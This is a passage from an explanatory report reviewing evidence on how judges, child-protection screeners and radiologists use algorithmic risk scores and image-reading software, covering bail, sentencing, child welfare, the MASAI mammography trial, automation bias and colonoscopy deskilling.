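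Some judges may have ignored the score until the law made them consider it, in which case part of the rise came from the prediction rather than the recommendation. To estimate how much, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. The jump in judges' decisions at that line implied that they had used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases before the reform. After allowing for the other cases, Albright found that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent at the borderline. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, about whom judges can hardly have learned anything new from the label "low risk".

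Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation shares the responsibility with the people who wrote it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* adds evidence from judges seeking re-election. Just before a competitive election, they were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and shortly afterwards they returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Both results fit a wish to avoid blame, but neither study observed the judges' motives. Some Kentucky judges may instead have thought that the legislature wanted fewer defendants to pay bail.

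In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac concluded that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration. This is compatible with the large change in bail decisions that Albright found, because a defendant who was spared money bail might otherwise have paid it and been released anyway.

Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. Stevenson's own study of Kentucky, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), found that before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to stay in jail before trial than those in cities and suburbs.

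When judges follow the same recommendations at different rates, defendants with the same risk score can be treated unequally. Suppose one judge follows the lenient recommendation in 80 per cent of cases and another in 40 per cent. If most of the first judge's defendants are white and most of the second's are Black, the recommendation helps white defendants more, even if each judge treats everyone in her own court alike. In the March 2024 version of her paper, Albright reported that the recommendations had widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, and she traced this to differences between judges. This result does not appear in the abstract of the 2025 version, so it deserves less weight than her main estimate.

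### Virginia: the same score, different sentences

Virginia introduced a sentencing score to keep people with nonviolent convictions out of prison. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, the state needed the space for violent offenders, who would serve longer terms after it abolished discretionary parole. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether this worked. Using 64,675 felony cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004, they compared offences that qualified for a score with offences that did not, before and after its introduction.

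Judges did pay attention to the score. Defendants just above the low-risk cut-off got sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months. But gains for some defendants roughly offset losses for others. In the online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score raised the chance of incarceration by 1 percentage point, from a base of 79 per cent. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7, which leaves little room for the reduction the state wanted. New felony convictions within three years didn't fall either.

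The score's modest accuracy may be part of the explanation. If one picks at random a person who reoffended and a person who did not, the one who reoffended has the higher score about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a much richer model for comparison, which included race and exact age, but it reached only 59 per cent. They suspect that people with low-level nonviolent convictions are too similar for a model to predict well which of them will reoffend.

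The judges' own choices also mattered. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, and allowed for differences between judges. Young defendants got sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older ones, and women about 12 per cent shorter than men. Black defendants got sentences about 12 per cent longer. Some of these gaps may reflect facts about the offence that judges heard but the court data do not include.

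Judges can openly justify leniency towards young defendants. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, by Stevenson and Slobogin, explains that young people are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long held them less responsible for what they do. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may accept the forecast and still think a long sentence unjust. Researchers who count such a decision as a prediction error misread it. No comparable reason would justify longer sentences for Black defendants than for others with the same score.

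It is less clear that the score itself worsened racial disparities. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, an early draft of the study found that these disparities grew in the courts that used the score most, where Black defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than comparable white defendants. The published appendix shows no clear change statewide.

Judges were more likely to reject lenient advice than harsh advice. They overrode 57 per cent of recommendations to divert a defendant from prison and 27 per cent of recommendations against diversion, according to figures from Stevenson and Doleac cited in the law article *Risk Assessment as Policy*. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* notes that judges also relied on the score less over time.

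Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations. Under the most lenient rule, which gave low-risk defendants no jail or prison time, incarceration fell by about 19 percentage points. Under a more cautious rule, which still gave 12 months in jail to low-risk defendants whom the guidelines would have sent to prison, it fell by about 7 points. But they also found that strict adherence would have meant longer sentences for young defendants, which many of the state's judges were evidently unwilling to impose.

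A more favourable study covers over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, recommendations for an alternative punishment clearly reduced jail time, although racial bias persisted. Yi-Jen Ho, the management scholar who presented the findings, said that about 14 per cent of defendants reoffended when judges followed these recommendations, compared with 25.71 per cent when judges chose incarceration instead (Tulane University). Overriding the score may have caused the extra crime, but judges may also have jailed people in whom they saw a danger that the score missed, in which case the gap would be a sign of good judgement.

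### Dane County: a randomised trial

Researchers in Kentucky and Virginia had to estimate what judges would have done without the recommendation or the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In the others, the researchers calculated the recommendation but did not show it to the judge. The counts below come from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

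| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| All | | 943 | 948 |

Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 24 per cent of cases when they saw it and 30 per cent when they did not. They imposed cash bail in 25 per cent of cases without the PSA and 26 per cent with it. If the PSA had an effect, it was mainly on which defendants had to pay.

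Random assignment also offers a way round the selective-labels problem. Call a cash-bail decision needless if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can count needless decisions directly. But chance formed the two groups, so both should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge either releases such a person, which is a harmless release, or sets needless bail. If one share goes up, the other must go down by the same amount:

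Pr(needless bail with PSA) − Pr(needless bail without PSA) = Pr(harmless release without PSA) − Pr(harmless release with PSA)

The records contain every quantity on the right-hand side. Suppose harmless releases make up 58 per cent of cases without the PSA and 60 per cent with it. Then 2 per cent of defendants avoided a needless demand for money because of the PSA, though nobody can identify which ones.

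In a trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges who saw the PSA made about as many errors as judges who did not. There was no significant improvement in needless bail, releases that ended in a new offence, or the two combined. They also found no sign that seeing the PSA made judges better at choosing when to overrule it.

Replacing the judges with the PSA would have led to substantially more needless bail. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases. Llama 3, an open-source language model that received the same inputs, was also harsher than the judges. The judges alone were clearly better than the PSA alone if a needless demand for bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release that ends in a new offence. With less weight on needless bail, the result was ambiguous, but the PSA was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

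This does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who asked whether an algorithm could choose better while jailing the same number of people. In Dane County, by contrast, the PSA recommended cash bail for many more people than the judges did. The county could make the PSA more lenient by raising the score at which it recommends bail, without changing how well it forecasts, so its harshness is partly due to the people who set that threshold. The PSA is also a short list of weights, far simpler than the New York algorithm.

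The trial's data are interim and cover about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method. They judge each decision only by what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond, and ignore whether cash bail would have prevented any misconduct.

### Does resistance protect judgement or hide it?

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews this research and concludes that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That conclusion holds for average effects, but evidence from Kentucky and Virginia suggests that who benefits can vary with the defendant's race, age and court. Judges who receive a score still have discretion, but they now use much of it to decide when to depart from the score.

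Ethnographers, who study people at work by spending time among them, have seen something similar. Albright cites fieldwork by Angèle Christin and by Dasha Pruss that found a gap, or "decoupling", between how designers and managers expect people to use an algorithm and how people actually use it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of judges who resisted a risk tool, criticises researchers for assuming without evidence that officials follow such tools uncritically. In practice judges follow them inconsistently, so a court can introduce risk scores with very little effect. The study traces the judges' resistance partly to the organisations they work in.

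Judges can have good reasons to resist an algorithm's recommendations. In Dane County, judges who followed every recommendation would have required bail unnecessarily more often. Judges in Virginia who did the same would have punished young people more severely than courts have traditionally thought fair. A judge may also know a decisive fact that the algorithm does not take into account, which Meehl called a "broken leg". Overrides can correct errors in the algorithm's data too, as they did among the child-protection screeners in the next case.

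Angelova and colleagues, however, found that most judges' overrides were no better than chance. The freedom to depart from a score is valuable only if judges use it on the right cases, and most of the judges in that study did not. The results from Dane County favour the judges, but they compare them with a cruder instrument that recommended bail more often. How much a court should welcome departures from its score depends on how good that score is.

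*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that anyone can inspect how a simple score is calculated, whereas judges are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody knows. Requiring judges to give reasons helps only partly, since a biased judge can write a respectable explanation. A legislature or court can also remove the choice. In Harris County, Texas, a rule requires prompt release for most minor charges, without any forecast of the individual's behaviour.

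Yet a recorded score also makes judges' discretion visible. Stevenson and Doleac needed Virginia's risk scores to show that Black defendants got longer sentences than others with the same score. When a judge ignores the score and the file shows neither that she did so nor why, her judgement stays hidden. If courts record each departure and the reason for it, others can examine the pattern, and a judge who is lenient with young defendants can defend that in public. A legal duty of human review, discussed under the Dutch childcare case, does little for the defendant if nobody looks at those records.

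## Child-protection screeners and a family risk score

A child-protection screener decides whether to have a family investigated, based on a phone call and a set of records. The hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Suppose a teacher reports that a boy keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. The screener can send a social worker to investigate or close the call, perhaps with an offer of help. An investigation burdens parents who have done nothing wrong, but a child may die if nobody comes, and the county cannot investigate every call.

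Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given screeners a score from 1 to 20. The software calculates it from hundreds of items in the county's records about the children and adults involved, including earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental-health services. Screeners could already look up these records, but there are too many to use systematically on every call.

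### What the score predicts

The first version of the tool contained two models, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. One estimated how likely each child was to be placed outside the home, and the other estimated how likely the child was to be the subject of a new call. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If a child scored 18 or more for placement, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still close the call, but only with a supervisor's approval.

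A second version followed in December 2018. Allegheny County (2019) describes its score as the likelihood of a later foster-care placement, but the current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of "harm within two years". These differ because a child can suffer for years without being removed from home, and removals depend partly on the agency's own habits. Foster care is still a useful stand-in for harm. In a Colorado county with a similar tool, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment.

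The screener has to judge whether the current allegation calls for a visit, which the score does not measure, so a screener can believe the score and still decide against it. Workers in Colorado learned the difference from examples. By law they must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency and a low score. They should not investigate an allegation that does not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and a high score.

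### When the displayed score was wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had shown wrong scores in some cases. The main cause was a faulty database query that returned zeros for information the records contained, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Other inputs differed because the facts changed, for example when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. Most errors were small, but some scores were more than 12 points too low.

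Nobody could ethically show screeners false scores on purpose, so the fault offered a rare test. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one shown on the screen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

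Screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its launch, but their choices matched the score more closely afterwards. Among cases whose correct score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The screeners were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then visited the homes of the investigated families. They opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Their decisions are a second opinion on the screeners' choices, though from the same agency.

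The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake, so they were more sceptical of a false label but still followed it more often than not. Automation bias does not explain all of the mistaken-label investigations, because many of these families probably had correct scores just below the threshold, and screeners might have investigated them anyway. Screeners showed little sign of discounting exaggerated scores below the highest range.

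De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners still heard the call and could open the original records, where the missing history was intact. The screeners had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. It is unclear whether screeners hired later would do as well. Bainbridge raised much the same question about the next generation of plant operators. The display showed no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led screeners to think they didn't need to check the records.

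Screeners investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at a much higher rate after the tool was introduced. Puzzlingly, the rate was about the same whatever score they saw. Perhaps the tool made them pay more attention to family history in general, even when the score was wrong.

The test shows that screeners can often catch a calculation error when they have the correct facts in front of them, but it does not show that they can improve on a correctly calculated score.

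### Race, and what workers hold against the score

The Associated Press obtained research on the tool and reported that the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation, and that workers disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. A 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions the tool would have made alone with those the workers made. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the study as finding that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken ones.

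This does not mean that introducing the tool widened the racial gap. Testing that requires comparing screeners' decisions with and without the score, whereas the critics' figures mostly describe the score alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the launch and found that the rate of investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. A tool can be more biased than the people who use it without making their decisions less equal, provided they correct it.

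Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions give some idea of why they depart from scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that it lacked context and put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors. They seldom changed their decision to match it, though they had no objection in principle to using an algorithm. They are right that these tools rely heavily on history, but only the children's later experience can show whether they were right to depart from the scores.

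### A randomised experiment in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Rhema Vaithianathan led the group that developed the county's tool, and also led the team behind Allegheny's. The tool predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. Nearly all its information came from records that workers could look up themselves, and it did not use the current allegation.

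In this county, teams of about five workers meet every weekday morning to discuss new reports. Someone reads the allegation aloud, others look up the family's records, and the team must agree on whether to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. For one group, the team could look up the score after hearing the allegation. For the other, the screen showed no score. Households stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Workers were free to ignore the tool, but according to their notes, they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

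Grimon and Mills then counted the children's hospital visits anywhere in the state, starting 30 days after the first report in the trial. The agency does not make these records, so using them avoids judging its decisions by its own later decisions. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p |
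|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma-related | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| With an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency visits that better care could have avoided | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Related to substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| With a diagnosis of maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| For assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

All six measures fell, but none of the individual changes was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. A combined index of the six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results. The clearest change was among the children with the most harm, with about 20 fewer than expected in the worst one per cent, but Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance either. The study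 also belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan helps to lead. It is good evidence that the tool helped, but it needs repeating because it covers only one county and the p-value for the index is so close to the threshold.

### Why workers did better without following the score

Teams with the tool investigated different families from those chosen by teams without it, but the families had similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring ones. The children they passed over later suffered less harm than the children passed over by teams without the tool. When they did investigate, the agency found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children, compared with 6 per cent without the tool. The investigators who visited the homes usually did not know the score.

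Grimon and Mills think the score helped workers concentrate on the information it left out. Imagine two families that both score 17. One has a long file, had a visit last month, and is now the subject of the same complaint again. The other also has a long file, but things had been quiet until the father started drinking again. The score does not reflect this difference because it leaves out the new call. A team that has the family's history summed up in a number can spend more of its meeting on what has changed.

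The teams' notes partly support this. When they had the tool, teams mentioned siblings or custody, and used words about time such as "new" and "prior", each about 4 percentage points more often. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the notes vary in detail, and the changes in wording are small. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any displayed number would have reminded workers to think about family history.

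They also distinguish the risk to a child from the benefit of a visit. Thirty per cent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so workers may have passed over some of them because another visit would have added little.

The trial did not test whether the tool would have done better alone, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that if it skipped children whom workers had investigated, those children would have been no worse off. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, teams with the tool still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was within the margin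 of error. The trial therefore shows augmentation, while synergy is likely but unproven.

Teams used their discretion well with children who scored 20, the highest possible score. Among those whom workers did not investigate, the harm index was later almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. When teams saw the score and still decided against a visit, the child usually turned out to be in no more danger than others, so a "mandatory" label like Allegheny's would have done little for these children.

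The results on inequality are less certain. Without the tool, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller with the tool, but the reductions could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills called them highly significant in an earlier version of the paper, but later found that the software had miscalculated the test.

Workers without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other children with similar scores. With the tool, this difference largely disappeared, but only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Workers also seem to have corrected the algorithm, because relying on it alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than they did.

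### The critics and the county

Critics mainly object that the tool has the most data on people who depend on public services. Youth Today describes an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, of how Allegheny's tool treated people who had used the county's mental-health programmes. A family that pays a private therapist usually has no such record with the county. The tool also counts past contact with the agency, so an investigation that finds nothing may still make the next one more likely, creating a feedback loop. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were no more likely to follow a high score in poor neighbourhoods than in better-off ones, but this does not answer the objection, which is about who gets a high score.

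The tool also raises the question of due process, the right to know and answer the case against you. The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that a lawyer filed a complaint with the US Justice Department for the Hackney family, alleging unlawful disability discrimination. She filed or helped with similar claims for two other families. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the department had been scrutinising the tool over such concerns.

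The county replies that the tool only supports its staff, who can overrule it. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, argued that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information, according to the NCJA, a US criminal-justice association. The county has published its methods and commissioned outside evaluations, and an ethical review judged the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), some families and child-welfare workers see considerable benefit in certain uses of such tools.

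The evidence from both counties supports the claim that workers do not simply obey the score. But when the faulty query changed scores in Allegheny, a parent could not have pointed out the error without knowing the score and the facts behind it. Publishing the tool's methods does not solve this, because they show how it works in general, not which records raised a particular family's score. Letting parents see and correct those records would address more of the objection than repeating that a person makes the decision.

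Allegheny's web page still describes the tool as in use, and the county has advised other places that were considering similar tools. Agencies in Colorado and California have adopted such tools, while Oregon dropped its own in 2022. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reports that the federal disability inquiry has produced no public findings, and that a new $6 million federal programme will pay child-welfare agencies to try predictive tools. The source is an anonymous newsletter that campaigns against such tools, so its account of the inquiry needs confirmation.

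## Doctors and image-reading systems

The child-protection workers in Colorado could add to the score partly because they had heard the allegation, which the score left out. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, has less extra information. The woman has no symptoms, and most of what the radiologist knows about her is in the picture that the software has also analysed. The radiologist can correct the software only by seeing something in the picture that it misses.

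### One mammogram in the reading room

In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they suspect cancer or disagree, a consensus conference may decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. The work is monotonous. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that radiologists in the German programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer, and that there are too few radiologists. Even with two readers, the programme detected only 70 to 72 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

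Software can score a mammogram before anyone has looked at it, and the clinic uses the score to decide how many radiologists will read the image. Hospitals also use software to decide which patients come first. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in four stroke centres where software checked brain scans for a blocked artery and alerted the whole team. Doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner.

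The software can also mark suspicious spots or suggest a diagnosis while the radiologist reads the image, as in the opening example of the box on the chest X-ray. Most of the experiments on reliance study this arrangement.

Software can also give its opinion after the radiologists have given theirs. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's output. If the software's score passed a set threshold, the mammogram went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The software could not influence the radiologists' initial opinions, so the conference had three independent opinions to compare.

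A clinic can even leave the whole reading to software. Sánchez reports a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which a program looked for eye damage and no specialist checked its results on the spot. The program detected eye damage in 87.2 per cent of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that image-reading software helps comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without software. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and supported the radiologists as they read. One radiologist read mammograms with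 scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10.

The trial's latest publication is *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers and colleagues. It deals with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. The readers overlooked some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the mammogram. Sánchez gives the main figures from this paper and an earlier one on the same women.

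| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of women with cancer whom screening identified) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with software found 29 per cent more cancers than screening without it, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. Readings fell because radiologists read only the mammograms with the top score twice and the rest once. If one mammogram in ten gets the top score, 100 mammograms take 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45 per cent fewer.

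The result for interval cancers is weaker than some reports suggest. The rate was 12 per cent lower with the software, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the difference could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that the software reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12 per cent. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether screening with the software was appreciably worse, and it was not. There were also fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89), but Sánchez treats these counts as descriptive only.

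The rates in the table imply that screening with software found about 75 more cancers, but that only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval between screenings. Without it, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been detected within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman; finding these is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the first view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is encouraging but not decisive, since a slow, harmless cancer would also tend to be small and confined to the breast. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

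### Why sorting differs from advising

A radiologist who gets advice on a case has to weigh it, and in most of the clinical studies discussed earlier, clinicians kept too many of their wrong opinions. Software that only sorts mammograms gives her no answer to accept or reject. It determines how much attention each mammogram gets from radiologists, who still interpret the images themselves.

Mistakes in sorting also do less harm. If a healthy woman's mammogram scores 10, a second radiologist reads it and probably finds nothing. If a woman with cancer gets a low score, one radiologist still reads her mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested MASAI's version of the software on past mammograms. Of the cancers that screening had found, 87.1 per cent had a score of 10, so about one in eight would have had only one reader. The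 score can be wrong about many women and still be useful, as long as it puts most of the cancers in a small group of mammograms.

Sorting alone cannot explain the extra cancers found in MASAI. Taking away the second reader from most mammograms saves work, but it does not make anyone more likely to spot a tumour. The radiologists may have read more carefully when they knew that a mammogram belonged to the riskiest group, followed the software's marks to spots they would otherwise have missed, or been less tired. The trial tested all of this as one package, so its results cannot show how much each part contributed.

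In practice, a score meant only for sorting can also act as advice, because a radiologist who knows that a mammogram scored 2 may look at it less closely. The only way to avoid this is to have the program handle its cases alone, as the eye-screening program did, but then nobody catches its mistakes. Leaving cases entirely to the program is most attractive where people are bad at judging when the software is wrong.

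### What wrong suggestions do to a reader

Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. In their experiment, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Next to each image they saw a category that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

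| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were good. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were bad, and even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

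Not all of this drop is automation bias, because the figures in the middle column come from radiologists who saw a correct suggestion, and some of them might have rated the image wrongly without it. The system's suggestions were also wrong far more often in the experiment than they are in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level are susceptible to automation bias, but not how often it causes them to make mistakes at work.

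A smaller study does have figures for unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. Among the cancers that the software had failed to mark, readers found a median of 71 per cent without prompts and 39 per cent with them (Sánchez). The software had given no wrong advice about these cancers, but the readers apparently took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. The researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the software missed, so this figure too is a poor guide to ordinary practice.

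People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. The doctors may therefore have been misled more because it is hard to weigh any advice when unsure than because they had a special faith in machines.

Sánchez suggests that advice does less harm when it is easy to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in a few seconds, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain the large effects that Dratsch and colleagues found when they gave readers a finished category, but not the results of the eye-tracking study, because a reader can check for a missing mark only by searching the whole image as if there were no software.

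Training doctors in AI may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through written cases with suggestions from a language model. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received the normal output. No untrained doctors took part, so the trial does not show whether the course helped.

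These findings are compatible with the benefits in MASAI. Suppose that software is wrong on 5 images out of 100, and that its errors lead a radiologist to misread two images she would otherwise have read correctly. If it also corrects four of her mistakes on the other 95, she still reads two more images correctly than she would have alone. A hospital that looks only at the total will see an improvement, even though two of its patients were worse off because she used the software.

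### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Working with software might also change how doctors perform without it. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

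Software that draws a box around suspicious tissue on the live video can raise the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found a rise of 8.1 percentage points, according to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection improved regardless of the doctor's skill across more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Several other observational studies found no benefit.

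Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. The same 19 doctors carried out both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

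It seems unlikely that the Polish doctors forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They had worked for an average of 27.6 years and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without software, whereas Bainbridge's operators lost their skill because they no longer practised. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. This looks like deskilling, a word they use in their title, but it is not the same as losing an ability. The doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the software to draw a box, and kept waiting when it was off.

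### Why the Polish study cannot settle the question

The before-and-after comparison in Poland cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes during the same period. On 1 January 2022, the country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the busier doctors may have looked less thoroughly.

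Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, among other things, and the decline remained. But they could adjust only for what was recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of the patients, and there were no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that could be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Unusually high rates are partly due to luck, so they tend to fall back towards the average even when nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this *regression to the mean* may explain part of the pattern.

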